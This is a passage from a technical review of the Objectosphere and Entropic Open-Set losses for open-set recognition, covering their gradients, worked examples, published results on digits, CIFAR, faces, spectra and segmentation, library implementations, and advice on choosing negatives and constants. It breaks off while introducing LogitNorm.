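The name "Objectosphere" refers to the region of feature space outside a sphere of radius ξ, where known samples should lie. A known sample inside the sphere incurs a penalty that grows with the square of its distance from the surface. For known samples outside the sphere, the norm term is zero regardless of feature magnitude.

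For negatives, if there are no biases, adding λ‖F‖² to J_E leaves F = 0 as the unique minimum for any λ above zero. This is Dhamija and colleagues' second theorem. J_E is never below log K and λ‖F‖² is never below zero, so their sum equals log K only where both are at their lowest values. Both are at F = 0, and ‖F‖² is zero nowhere else. For fixed class weights, the negative loss is also a strictly convex function of F, so it has no other local minima. Neither result applies to the loss as a function of all the network's weights, or to inputs unlike the negatives.

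### What a bias term changes

Both theorems still hold if all the biases are equal, because the softmax is then uniform at F = 0. If the biases differ, the entropic term and the norm penalty reach their minima at different values of F.

A classifier with two classes and a single feature can show this. Let W_1 = 1 and W_2 = −1, with biases b_1 = 1 and b_2 = 0. At F = 0 the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. They are equal at F = −0.5, where both logits are 0.5. The norm penalty pulls F back towards zero, so the minimum of the full loss lies between −0.5 and 0. With λ = 0.01 it is at about −0.49, and with λ = 1 it is at about −0.16, where the probabilities are still 0.66 and 0.34. A large λ therefore makes the feature vectors of negatives shorter but leaves the classifier more confident about them. Leaving the bias out of the final layer avoids the problem, but common libraries include one by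 default.

### Gradients and an example with four classes

The negative term can be rewritten as the logarithm of the summed exponentials minus the mean logit. Differentiating that gives the effect on each logit:

known sample of class c: ∂J_E/∂l_j = S_j − 1 if j = c, and S_j otherwise

negative sample: ∂J_E/∂l_j = S_j − 1/K

For a negative, gradient descent lowers every logit whose class has more than its equal share of probability and raises the others. The gradient with respect to the feature vector adds the effect of the norm penalty:

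negative sample: ∂J_R/∂F = (S_1 − 1/K) W_1 + … + (S_K − 1/K) W_K + 2λF

known sample with ‖F‖ below ξ: ∂J_R/∂F = (S_1 W_1 + … + S_K W_K) − W_c − 2λ(ξ − ‖F‖) · F/‖F‖

Descent moves against the gradient, so for unknown samples the gradient 2λF pulls the feature vector straight towards the origin, with a strength proportional to the vector's length. For known samples, the penalty pushes the vector straight outwards, most strongly near the origin and not at all once its length reaches ξ. The norm terms alone never change a feature vector's direction.

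In this example, four classes have no biases and their weight vectors are unit vectors along the four coordinate axes, so the feature vector equals the list of logits. With λ = 0.01 and ξ = 10, five samples have the following losses.

| Sample | F | Cross-entropy or entropic term | Norm term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, class 1 | (6, 0, 0, 0) | 0.007 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Known, class 1, misclassified | (0, 6, 0, 0) | 6.01 | 0.16 | 6.17 |
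| Negative | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 2.39 | 0.09 | 2.48 |
| Negative | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| Negative | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

The negative at (3, 0, 0, 0) has probabilities of 0.870 for class 1 and 0.043 for each of the others. Its entropic term is log(e³ + 3) − 3/4 = 2.39, compared with a minimum of log 4 = 1.39. The gradient on the logits is (0.620, −0.207, −0.207, −0.207), and the norm penalty adds 0.06 to the first entry. A gradient step of size one applied directly to the feature vector would move it to about (2.32, 0.21, 0.21, 0.21), reducing the entropic term to 1.89 and the norm to 2.35. The norm penalty has little effect at this λ because nine-tenths of the gradient on the first entry comes from the entropic term.

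However, EOS alone would not shorten the negative at (5, 5, 5, 5), which has a length of 10. Its probabilities are already equal, so the entropic gradient is zero. Only the norm penalty shortens it, with a pull of 0.1 on each entry.

For the correctly classified known sample, the balance between the two terms is reversed. Cross-entropy pushes the sample's first entry outwards by only 0.007, because the classifier is already confident, while the norm penalty pushes it by 2 · 0.01 · (10 − 6) = 0.08. The norm penalty therefore causes most of the increase in feature magnitude once a known sample is easy to classify.

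The misclassified sample gets the same outward push of 0.08, but along the axis of the wrong class. Cross-entropy pushes inward along that axis with a force of 0.99, so the vector still shortens along it, as it should. If λ were 1, the outward push would be 8 and the vector would lengthen towards the wrong class. The norm penalty does not depend on whether the prediction is correct, so it works against cross-entropy's tendency to shorten the vectors of misclassified samples.

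The raw value of ξ matters less than the separation between known and unknown samples, as Dhamija and colleagues also say. Vareto and colleagues note that a larger ξ scales up all deep features, and that smaller weights in the last layer can compensate. If every feature vector doubles and every W_c halves, the logits stay the same. Suppose a known sample has norm 6 and a negative has norm 3, which together add 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 to the loss. Scaling all features by 4/3, and shrinking the weights to match, gives norms of 8 and 4 and lowers the combined penalty to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, without changing the predictions or the ratio between the norms. Dhamija and colleagues warn that ξ can also affect the learning rate.

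### Versions that differ from the paper

Several published versions of these losses differ in ways that change their behaviour. Van den Bergh and colleagues print the known-sample penalty as max(0, ξ − ‖F‖²), which squares the norm but not the difference. The penalty therefore reaches zero at a norm of √ξ, or about 3.2 when ξ = 10. Its outward push is proportional to the current norm, so it is weakest for known samples near the origin, where the push in the 2018 formula is strongest. If their code follows the printed formula, their values of ξ do not carry over to the original loss.

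The Python library pytorch-ood follows the 2018 formula. *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.objectosphere* sets both λ and ξ to 1 by default. In the four-class example, a ξ of 1 would remove the penalty for every known sample, while the penalty on negatives would be a hundred times stronger than in the table. The library's description of EOS, in *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.entropy*, omits the minus sign in the term for negatives. The code has the correct sign, but anyone who copied the formula from the description would train the network to be as confident as possible on negatives.

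Ludwig, another machine-learning library, departs further from the paper. According to its documentation, *Open set recognition*, its version maximises the Shannon entropy of the probabilities for negatives. This has the same optimum as the 2018 term but a very different gradient far from it. For logits of (3, 0, 0, 0), the gradient on the top logit is 0.34 with Shannon entropy and 0.62 with EOS. For logits of (10, 0, 0, 0), it is 0.0014 with Shannon entropy and 0.75 with EOS. The entropy term therefore barely corrects the negatives that most need correction, which are those the network confidently takes for a known class.

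Ludwig also applies the norm penalty to the logits instead of the features. Zero logits always give a flat softmax, so the final layer can have biases in this version. But the penalty does not limit the component of the feature vector orthogonal to every W_c, so a negative can have a long feature vector and still produce logits of exactly zero.

The documentation includes a toy run with four known clusters of points and two clusters of negatives.

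| Loss | Top probability, known | Top probability, negative | Logit norm, known | Logit norm, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.998 | 0.741 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| EOS | 0.974 | 0.273 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Objectosphere | 0.874 | 0.363 | 13.8 | 2.4 |

Objectosphere produces the largest difference in norm, but EOS produces the largest ratio of norms and the clearest difference in probability. The text beside the table gives norms of about 5.2 and 0.2 for Objectosphere, which do not match the table. The run is too small to rank the two losses, and it tests rejection only on the kind of sample used as negatives.

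### Digits, letters and other images

Dhamija and colleagues' 2018 experiments used ten known classes and very small images. The digit experiment used LeNet++, a convolutional network with two features. One copy trained only on digits, with ordinary softmax cross-entropy. Three others also trained on letters from the NIST collection, one each with a background class, EOS and Objectosphere. Their published code trains each network for 70 epochs and keeps the version with the lowest validation loss. It also inverts the MNIST images so that every dataset has dark marks on a light background, which removes a cue that would have made rejection too easy.

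They measured the feature norms and the entropy of the softmax scores on test samples. The means are below, with standard deviations for the norms.

| Loss | Norm, known | Norm, unknown | Entropy, known | Entropy, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 94.9 ± 27.5 | 32.3 ± 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.318 |
| EOS | 50.1 ± 17.4 | 1.5 ± 2.5 | 0.050 | 1.984 |
| Objectosphere | 76.8 ± 28.6 | 2.2 ± 4.7 | 0.056 | 2.031 |

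The highest possible entropy with ten classes is 2.30, so both new losses led the network to assign nearly equal probabilities to the ten classes when an input came from a class it had never seen. EOS did this without a term for feature length, as the derivative above suggests. It also shortened the features of the known digits by almost half.

Dhamija and colleagues conclude that Objectosphere separates the norms most. This is true of the difference between the means, which is 75 for Objectosphere, 63 for softmax and 49 for EOS. But by that measure EOS would be worse than plain softmax, which is clearly wrong. Dividing each difference by the typical spread of the two groups gives about 2.7 for softmax, 3.9 for EOS and 3.6 for Objectosphere. These ratios are rough, since the norms of unknown samples are far from normally distributed, but they give no reason to prefer Objectosphere in this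 network. This is expected in a two-dimensional feature space, because zero is usually already the only minimum of the entropic term.

The classification results favour Objectosphere slightly. The table gives the CCR at an FPR of 0.001.

| Unknown samples | Number | Softmax | Background class | EOS | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | 10,032 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| NotMNIST | 18,724 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
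| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The most informative comparison is with the background class, because that network was trained on the same letters. On Devanagari, replacing the background class with EOS roughly doubled the share of digits that the system accepted and classified correctly. Most of that advantage disappears at looser thresholds. At an FPR of 0.1, the background class reached 0.93 and both new losses reached 0.98.

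The difference between EOS and Objectosphere is much less certain. An FPR of 0.001 on Devanagari means ten accepted characters, and an FPR of 0.0001 means only one. EOS reached 0.71 and Objectosphere 0.74 at the lower rate. The paper doesn't report how much these results vary across repeated runs, and it reports that EOS matched or beat Objectosphere with some random starting weights.

Of the three test sets, only Devanagari combines new classes with an appearance similar to digits. NotMNIST contains the letters A to J in many typefaces, so its classes are among the negatives and only the style is new. CIFAR-10 photographs look nothing like digits, and even the plain softmax network rejected most of them. The benefit also depended on the negatives, since the network did not become robust to letters when those were CIFAR images.

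Dhamija and colleagues included two outside methods in the digit experiments. OpenMax models each known class from the features of its training samples, then estimates the probability that an input belongs to none of them. They plot its curve for the 10,032 Devanagari characters and describe their own losses as significantly better, but give no numbers for OpenMax. The comparison is uneven because OpenMax uses no negatives, while the networks trained with the new losses saw a whole alphabet of them. The comparison with an ensemble of networks by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) is uneven for the same reason. The ensemble was trained on digits and adversarial versions of them, and did worse than the new losses on NotMNIST.

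### CIFAR-10 and the product of softmax score and norm

The larger experiment used a ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, with a 1,024-dimensional feature layer. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 were the known classes. Dhamija and colleagues split the superclasses (broad categories) of CIFAR-100 in half. One half supplied the negatives, and the other supplied a test set of 4,500 unknown images. A second test set contained 26,032 house numbers from SVHN.

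This experiment also introduced a new score. Since Objectosphere trains known and unknown samples to have different norms, the norm can be part of the test as well:

score(x) = S_c(x) · ‖F(x)‖, for the class c with the largest softmax score

Suppose an unknown input has a softmax score of 0.99 and a norm of 4, and a known input has a softmax score of 0.98 and a norm of 12. The softmax score alone ranks the unknown input higher. The products are about 4.0 and 11.8, so the new score correctly ranks the known input higher. The product has no upper limit, so its threshold has to come from validation data. Dhamija and colleagues call the combination of Objectosphere training and this score "Scaled Objectosphere". The table shows the CCR for each method.

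| Unknown samples | FPR | Softmax | Background class | EOS | Objectosphere | Objectosphere, product score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.0001 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| SVHN | 0.001 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| SVHN | 0.1 | 0.647 | 0.698 | 0.621 | 0.689 | 0.701 |
| CIFAR-100 subset | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
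| CIFAR-100 subset | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 subset | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On SVHN, EOS did worse than plain softmax at every FPR. The loss must have contributed, because the background-class method, trained on the same negatives, did slightly better than softmax. The choice of negatives may also have contributed, since house numbers are unlike the objects and animals of CIFAR-100. With the norm penalty added, Objectosphere with an ordinary softmax score beat plain softmax at three of the four rates and fell just short at the strictest one.

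Only the product score led at every FPR on both test sets. On SVHN, its advantage over the background class shrank from 0.09 at an FPR of 0.001 to 0.003 at an FPR of 0.1, while on the CIFAR-100 subset it stayed at 0.06 or more. All methods performed far worse on the CIFAR-100 subset than in the digit experiment. At an FPR of 0.001 on that subset, even the best system rejected or misclassified about three-quarters of the known images.

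Multiplying the softmax score by the feature norm did not help in the two-dimensional digit network, possibly because with two features there is normally no direction in which the feature vector can vary without changing the softmax. With 1,024 features there are many such directions, so the norm contains information that the softmax score lacks.

The score in pytorch-ood multiplies the softmax score by the norm of the logits instead of the norm of the features. The norm of the logits does not depend on any part of F that is orthogonal to all the class weights, so the two scores can rank inputs differently, and results for one may not hold for the other.

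The table also lacks a control, because Dhamija and colleagues report the product only for networks trained with Objectosphere. Ordinary networks often have a gap in norm too, so a plain softmax or background-class network might also have gained from this score. Without those figures, we cannot tell how much of the lead comes from the loss and how much from the scoring method. Vareto and colleagues, who trained a small network with the Objectosphere loss to recognise faces, tried scores that use feature magnitude but ran into several unresolved problems. They settled on the cosine between feature vectors, which ignores length.

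All these tests use classifiers that receive one image at a time, although the paper by Dhamija and colleagues presents object detectors as a main application. A conference reviewer asked for an experiment inside a working detector, but the published version does not include one.

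## Choosing negative samples and constants, and recognising failure

The negative samples used in training largely determine how a network trained with these losses treats an unknown input. Choosing them also comes before choosing ξ and λ, because those constants are usually set using the same samples.

### How close the negatives should be

In Dhamija and colleagues' digit experiment, training with letters as negatives also made the network robust to CIFAR photographs, but training with CIFAR photographs did not make it robust to letters. Their explanation is that letters share many attributes with digits. The network has to learn fine distinctions to tell the two apart, whereas almost any feature separates a digit from a photograph of a truck. Synthetic noise, which Ludwig's documentation lists as a possible source of negatives, is even less like a digit than a photograph is, so it would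 probably teach the network little about unknown inputs that resemble digits.

*GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) measured this closeness inside a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy. The outlier data came from TIN-597, a set of ImageNet classes absent from TinyImageNet. The first column below gives the distance of the feature vectors from the average known feature vector, divided by the same distance for the training images. The second gives the cosine between a feature vector and the nearest class mean.

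| Source of features | Relative norm | Cosine to nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|
| Known training images | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Outlier data (TIN-597) | 0.833 | 0.714 |
| Near OOD test images | 0.836 | 0.719 |
| Far OOD test images | 0.761 | 0.699 |
| Mixed features | 0.859 | 0.906 |
| Shuffled features | 1.100 | 0.096 |

The outlier data and the near OOD images have almost the same values on both measures. However, a norm penalty acts on the distance from the origin, and the groups differ less in that distance. The average distance was 6.25 for known images and 5.93 for OOD images, a ratio of 0.95.

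Abrahao then divided the outliers into bands by cosine and trained with one band at a time, using outlier exposure (OE), which is nearly the same loss as EOS.

| Outliers used | Number | AUROC, near OOD | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8803 | 95.2% |
| Cosine 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,289 | 0.8882 | 87.9% |
| Cosine 0.7 to 0.85 | 15,526 | 0.9399 | 93.7% |
| Cosine above 0.85 | 13,035 | 0.9445 | 94.4% |
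| All | 29,850 | 0.9414 | 94.2% |

On this evidence, Abrahao argues that outliers work by calibrating the boundary around the known classes rather than by covering the space of possible unknowns. The top band, with less than half of the images, did as well as the full set. But the bands differ greatly in size, so Abrahao warns that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the cosine from that of the number of images, and offers it only as qualitative evidence. The claim that distant outliers barely help is based on 1,289 images, or 4% of the set. The top band's lead over the full set is also too small to matter. It is 0.003, while a different table in the paper gives the full set an AUROC of 0.949 over three runs.

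The two tables are also slightly inconsistent. The band counts imply an average cosine of at least 0.757, but the first table gives 0.714. The lower figure may be a median, or the features may have been centred differently. It is therefore safer to recompute the distribution on your own network before using 0.85 as a cut-off for selecting negatives.

Results can also look better than they should when the training outliers closely match the unknowns used for testing. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, Abrahao tested OE on unknowns from TinyImageNet, which, like the training outliers, comes from ImageNet, and from CIFAR-10, which does not.

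| Outliers used in training | AUROC, TinyImageNet | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.809 | 0.776 |
| TIN-597 | 0.999 | 0.774 |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 0.952 | 0.751 |

The near-perfect score on TinyImageNet probably comes from the images' shared source, since the classes in the two sets do not overlap. On CIFAR-10, neither set of outliers beat training with no outliers. Negatives should therefore match the known images in camera, resolution and processing as well as in subject. Otherwise the network can lower its loss by learning to recognise where an image came from.

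### When negatives are too close

Van den Bergh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on three ImageNet protocols that differ in how closely the negatives resemble the known classes. Where the resemblance was strong, known classes similar to the negatives also lost feature magnitude, a problem that was not evident in the digit experiment. This effect, which they call magnitude collapse, makes a class's accuracy vary with its average feature magnitude, so the system rejects some known classes far more often than others.

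A simple calculation illustrates the mechanism. Suppose images of a known breed of dog and images of a negative breed produce the same feature vector, of length r, and there are n negatives for every known image. The norm terms for one known image and its n negatives add up to

λ · [(ξ − r)² + n · r²]

which is smallest at r = ξ / (1 + n). With equal numbers, the known breed ends up at half the intended length, and with three negatives per known image at a quarter. In practice the network can partly separate the breeds, so the effect is weaker, but the direction is the same.

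Van den Bergh and colleagues recommend a background class when negatives look like known classes. It probably works better than the norm penalty when the network can still tell the two apart, because the network can learn features specific to the negatives and use them as evidence. The norm penalty discourages every feature that a negative activates, including those the known class needs. If a negative and a known input are truly indistinguishable, a background class has the same difficulty as the norm penalty, because the network must split the probability between the two classes.

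This seems to contradict Abrahao's finding that the closest outliers work best, but the tests differ in loss and scale. Abrahao used OE with ten coarse classes, which leave plenty of room between a class and its nearest outliers, and van den Bergh and colleagues found that small tests with negatives do not predict results on ImageNet. It seems sensible to start with negatives from neighbouring classes and then check each of the known classes nearest to them. If the feature norms of those known classes fall, the options are a background class or more distant negatives, which protect less against unknowns close to the known classes.

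### Synthetic negatives

If no suitable images exist, negatives can be made from the known samples. One method, mixing, averages the feature vectors of two classes. The mixed vectors stay close to the class means: in Abrahao's measurements, their cosine similarity to the means was 0.906, compared with 0.719 for real near-OOD images. Penalising the length of the mixed vectors could therefore also shorten the features of known images that lie between two classes.

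Shuffling keeps individual values from real data but breaks up the combinations that mark a class. For example, exchanging the second entries of the feature vectors (4, 0, 3) and (0, 5, 1) gives (4, 5, 3) and (0, 0, 1). Shuffled features look like poor substitutes for those of real near OOD images because they point in different directions, with a cosine of 0.096.

Abrahao tried pulling shuffled features towards zero length while training on the known samples with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 this raised the AUROC of the largest softmax score by 0.038 and lowered that of a nearest-neighbour score by 0.003. On CIFAR-100 it lowered the softmax AUROC from 0.803 to 0.790. The paper also lists scores based on the norm as "broken" under this loss, but gives no figure. This is hard to interpret because the paper's histograms show the gap in norm between known and near OOD images widening from 0.32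 to 0.81. Abrahao's own loss replaces the zero target with one that varies by sample.

There is little evidence on using generated images as negatives with norm penalties. Van den Bergh and colleagues use only real negatives. Abrahao left out OpenGAN, which trains a generator to produce outliers, because its training did not converge on CIFAR. Until someone compares generated and real negatives under the same norm penalty, a builder who has real images of neighbouring classes has little reason to prefer generated ones.

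### Setting ξ and λ by cross-class validation

Dhamija and colleagues suggest choosing ξ and λ by holding out some of the negative classes. For each pair of values, one trains the network with about half of the negative classes and tests rejection on the other half, which stands in for unknown samples. This leaves the real unknown test set untouched.

Cross-class validation is much easier if spaniels are in one half and terriers in the other than if all dogs are in one half and all vehicles in the other. Splitting by broad category therefore gives a more cautious estimate. Both halves still usually come from the same collection of images, so this validation cannot reveal a dependence on image source like the one in Abrahao's CIFAR-100 test.

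The criterion should be the CCR at a false positive rate acceptable for the application, together with the accuracy on known classes. Measuring accuracy reveals any pair of constants that separates the norms well but lowers accuracy by several points. Dhamija and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure adds complexity and computation. Even four values of ξ and three of λ require 12 training runs, or 24 if the two halves also swap roles. EOS has neither constant, so it does not need this procedure and is the natural first loss to try.

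Feature norms from an EOS network can narrow the search for constants. If nearly all known samples already exceed ξ, the outward push does nothing and only the pull on negatives remains. Setting ξ near the median known norm activates the push for about half of the known samples. To choose λ, one can compare the entropic term and the norm penalty on a typical negative before full training. In the plain digit network, unknown characters had an average norm of 32. A negative with that norm adds about 1,000 to the loss at λ = 1 and about 10 at λ = 0.01. The entropic term is usually a few units, so at λ = 1 the norm penalty would dominate the early updates.

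### The layer, the biases and the weight of negatives

When a LayerNorm precedes the final linear layer, the penalty may have to apply to the features before the LayerNorm. Abrahao tried this in a ViT-B/16, a transformer, while the classifier still used the features after the LayerNorm. The AUROC on near OOD images was only 0.679. But the network classified just 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and Abrahao had no matching transformer trained without the penalty, so the result is weak evidence for or against applying the penalty there.

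The softmax of the bias vector alone shows how much unequal biases matter in a given network. If its largest probability is well above 1/K, the final layer should have no bias.

The weight of the negatives is a third constant that is easy to overlook. By default, pytorch-ood averages the loss over the whole batch, so a data loader that changes the mix of known samples and negatives also changes their weights. It is safer to average the two groups separately and multiply the negative average by an explicit weight.

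Abrahao's tests with shuffled features suggest that more negatives are not always better. These tests used the varying norm target, on CIFAR-10.

| Synthetic negatives per known sample | AUROC, largest softmax score | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.883 | 95.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.894 | 95.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.891 | 94.8% |
| 1 | 0.879 | 93.9% |

With one negative per known sample, the AUROC was slightly below the plain network's 0.880. Real negatives are more varied and may work at a higher ratio, but the loss of accuracy on known classes is a reason to tune the ratio along with λ.

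### A minimum feature norm or a minimum logit norm

The pytorch-ood library penalises the feature norm, as the 2018 paper does, while Ludwig penalises the norm of the logits. ξ therefore sets a minimum feature norm in pytorch-ood and a minimum logit norm in Ludwig. Smaller class weights can offset longer features, but they cannot offset larger logits, because the logits are computed after the weights are applied. As a result, a ξ of 10 refers to the same scale for every classifier in Ludwig, whereas in pytorch-ood its meaning depends on the size of the weights.

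A large logit norm does not guarantee a confident prediction. The logits (4, 0, 0, 0) have a norm of 4. Adding 4 to each gives (8, 4, 4, 4), which has a norm of 10.6 and exactly the same probabilities. The network can therefore reach the minimum norm for known samples by raising all their logits together. This may have happened in Ludwig's toy run, where Objectosphere gave known samples a larger logit norm than EOS did but a lower top probability. The feature version has a similar problem, because a component of the feature vector at right angles to all the class weight vectors adds length without changing the logits.

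Ludwig also fixes the weight of the penalty on short known samples at 1, while the weight of the penalty on negatives is adjustable and defaults to 0.1. With the default ξ of 10, the fixed weight is large enough for the norm penalty to override cross-entropy on a misclassified sample and make the error more confident, as in the four-class example. Lowering ξ weakens this effect, and so would adding a weight to the known-sample term in the code.

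The user also has to tell Ludwig which label marks the negatives, by giving the label's number. Ludwig numbers classes by their frequency in the training data, so adding data can change the order. The same number may then refer to a known class, whose vectors the loss would shrink towards zero. If the user leaves the setting empty, the loss treats the negatives as another known class and lengthens their vectors. Training can continue despite either mistake, so it is worth checking after the first epoch that the negatives' vectors are getting shorter.

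Ludwig and pytorch-ood also use different scores. Ludwig's documentation suggests a threshold on either the largest probability or the logit norm. pytorch-ood negates the product score, so higher values indicate unknown inputs, the reverse of the convention for the CCR and FPR above.

### Faces on a watchlist

Vareto and colleagues applied the losses to watchlists, where a system should recognise a few enrolled people and ignore everyone else. They kept large pre-trained face networks fixed and trained a small adapter network on the outputs. They applied the norm penalty to the adapter's last hidden layer of 256 units, with ξ = 1 and λ = 0.01. They chose these values on UCCS, a set of surveillance images from a university campus, and reused them on two other datasets. The table gives the CCR at an FPR of 0.01 with features from the ArcFace network. The first column is for comparing the original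 features without an adapter.

| Dataset | No adapter | Softmax | Background class | EOS | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 0.995 | 0.823 | 0.893 | 0.985 | 0.989 |
| UCCS | 0.701 | 0.660 | 0.671 | 0.713 | 0.724 |
| IJB-C | 0.772 | 0.449 | 0.388 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

Objectosphere beat the original features only on UCCS, and only slightly. With features from VGGFace2, a weaker network, its gain on UCCS was larger, from 0.449 to 0.564, though EOS did slightly better at 0.572. The system compares faces by cosine similarity, which ignores feature length, so these results measure only the norm penalty's effect on feature direction.

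The penalty clearly hurt performance on IJB-C, where Objectosphere did worse than EOS, possibly because image quality itself affects feature length. The negatives came from LFW, which consists mostly of sharp, near-frontal faces. Known people were also enrolled with good still photographs, but the test images were mainly blurred or low-resolution. Vareto and colleagues think the adapter fitted good images too closely and so rejected many of the poor ones.

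Vareto and colleagues then replaced the LFW negatives with a second group of people from IJB-C. This separated the norms of known and unknown faces better, and the losses that use negatives outperformed the original features. But the same group served as the unknown people in the test, so the experiment measures rejection of classes used as negatives in training. As Vareto and colleagues say, the result is an upper reference point that real watchlists would rarely reach.

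### Chemical spectra

Balytskyi, Bendesky and colleagues (2021), in *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach*, identified chemicals from how they scatter laser light. Twenty amino acids were the known classes, ten other chemicals served as negatives, and ten more served as unknowns.

| Method | Threshold | Unknown spectra accepted | Known spectra rejected |
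|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.99 | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| EOS | 0.93 | 0% | 2.37% |
| Objectosphere | 0.91 | 0% | 0.26% |

These are the best results reported for any application of the loss, but the test was easy. The microscope recorded a grid of 100 by 100 spectra over an area 50 micrometres wide, and five-sixths of all spectra went into training. If the split was random, a test spectrum may lie half a micrometre from a training spectrum of the same crystal. New samples measured on another day would be a harder test.

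Balytskyi and colleagues chose the two constants by minimising the share of known spectra that the network rejected. They describe no separate validation data for choosing the constants or the thresholds. Because the criterion does not count accepted unknowns, a network that accepted every input would score perfectly. Their penalty for known samples compares ξ with the squared norm, so their constants would not carry over to the 2018 formula.

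### Pixels and laser scans

Most recent uses are in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image and should mark the pixels of unfamiliar objects. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) gives the network two output branches, one of which assigns pixels to the known classes. The other is trained with the Objectosphere loss and a contrastive loss, which groups features of the same class, so that the features of known pixels lie on a sphere and those of unknown pixels lie near its centre. The classifier does not have to use the penalised features, although both branches share the earlier layers.

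Driving datasets are a convenient source of negatives. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) uses the pixels that annotators of Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, marked as "void". These come from the same camera and scenes as the known pixels, which avoids the mismatch that hurt the face system. The method sets a target norm of at least 1 for known pixels because its contrastive loss works on vectors of length one. *A Novel Decomposed Feature-Oriented Framework for Open-Set Semantic Segmentation on LiDAR Data* (2025) applies the idea to laser scans and adds a centre loss that pulls the features of each known class closer together.

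*Open-World Semantic Segmentation with Sensitivity Modeling* (Varvarigos, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) uses the unsquared norm penalty, with ξ = 1 and a weight of 0.5. This penalty pulls a negative sample's features towards zero with the same force at any norm. The squared version pulls twenty times harder at a norm of 10 than at 0.5, and hardly at all near zero. The paper's anomaly score for this branch is max(0, 1 − ‖F‖/ξ), which is zero for every pixel with a norm above ξ. If unknown pixels also exceed ξ, as the face features did in the IJB-C tests, this score cannot distinguish them from known ones.

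Adding the norm term to plain cross-entropy raised the mean overlap between predicted and true regions on Cityscapes from 63.2% to 64.2%. This measures only the known classes, so it suggests the penalty did no harm there but does not show that it helped rejection. On BDD-Anomaly, which contains unfamiliar objects on roads, Varvarigos and colleagues' reproduction of the two-branch design had an AUROC of 0.634. Their full model, which adds a third branch that looks for irregular local texture and also changes the segmentation losses, reached 0.658. Both figures are low for a safety application. The third branch alone raised the AUROC by only about 0.005. They justify this branch by noting that a partly hidden unfamiliar object can have a norm within the known range.

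### Signs of failure

Norm histograms can overlap for several reasons, and plotting each group of samples separately can help identify the cause. If the training negatives still have long feature vectors, λ may be too small or the code may be using the wrong label. If the training negatives have short vectors but held-out negative classes have long ones, the set of negatives is too narrow. If known samples have long vectors in training but short ones in testing, the two sets of known images differ, as they did in IJB-C.

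A histogram that pools all known classes can hide magnitude collapse, but plotting each class's accuracy against its average norm can reveal it. If accuracy rises with the norm, and the classes with the smallest norms are those that resemble the negatives, the penalty is suppressing features needed to recognise those classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that post-hoc scores sensitive to the norm worsen the damage.

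Lost accuracy on known classes appears at the right-hand end of the OSCR curve, where the system rejects nothing, but it may not be caused by the norm penalty. On IJB-C with ArcFace features, accuracy there was 0.903 without an adapter, 0.670 with an adapter trained by plain softmax and 0.827 with Objectosphere. Training an adapter on so few images caused most of the loss, and training with negatives recovered part of it. Without the plain softmax adapter as a control, the norm penalty would have seemed responsible for the whole drop from 0.903 to 0.827.

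Some differences between losses are no larger than the differences between two runs with the same loss. Dhamija and colleagues found that the ranking of EOS and Objectosphere changed with the starting weights of the digit network. Balytskyi and colleagues trained their network five times on all 40 chemicals and got accuracies from 97.5% to 99.98%. Running each loss three to five times and reporting the spread is a reasonable minimum before preferring one loss to another.

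A system may learn to reject only the negative classes it was trained on. This is the easiest failure to miss, because every figure computed during training looks good. Cross-class validation already provides the data to detect it: new images of the negative classes used in training, and images of the held-out negative classes. If a system accepts 2% of the first group and 30% of the second at the same threshold, it has mostly learned to recognise its training negatives. More varied negatives might fix this, but changing ξ or λ probably won't.

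## Later objectives: normalised logits and norm targets that vary by sample

The Objectosphere loss needs negative samples, which some builders don't have. It also rearranges the feature vectors, which can harm detectors that rely on distances between them. One common detector, the nearest-neighbour score, takes the distance from an image's feature vector to the k-th closest feature vector among the training images and treats the input as unknown if that distance is large. Several losses published since 2022 address one or both problems. Some remove the norm from training, and one gives each artificial outlier its own target norm.

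### Dividing by the logit norm

Cross-entropy favours longer logit vectors for training images that the network already classifies correctly, for the same reason that it favours longer feature vectors. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* tracked the average length of the logit vector while a network learned CIFAR-10. The length grew for house numbers from SVHN as well as for known images, and the softmax scores of both groups ended up close to one. The paper's remedy, LogitNorm, divides the logits by their own length before the softmax. For a known sample of class c, the loss is

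−log { exp(l_c / (τ‖l‖)) / [exp(l_1 / (τ‖l‖)) + … + exp(l_K / (τ‖l‖))] }

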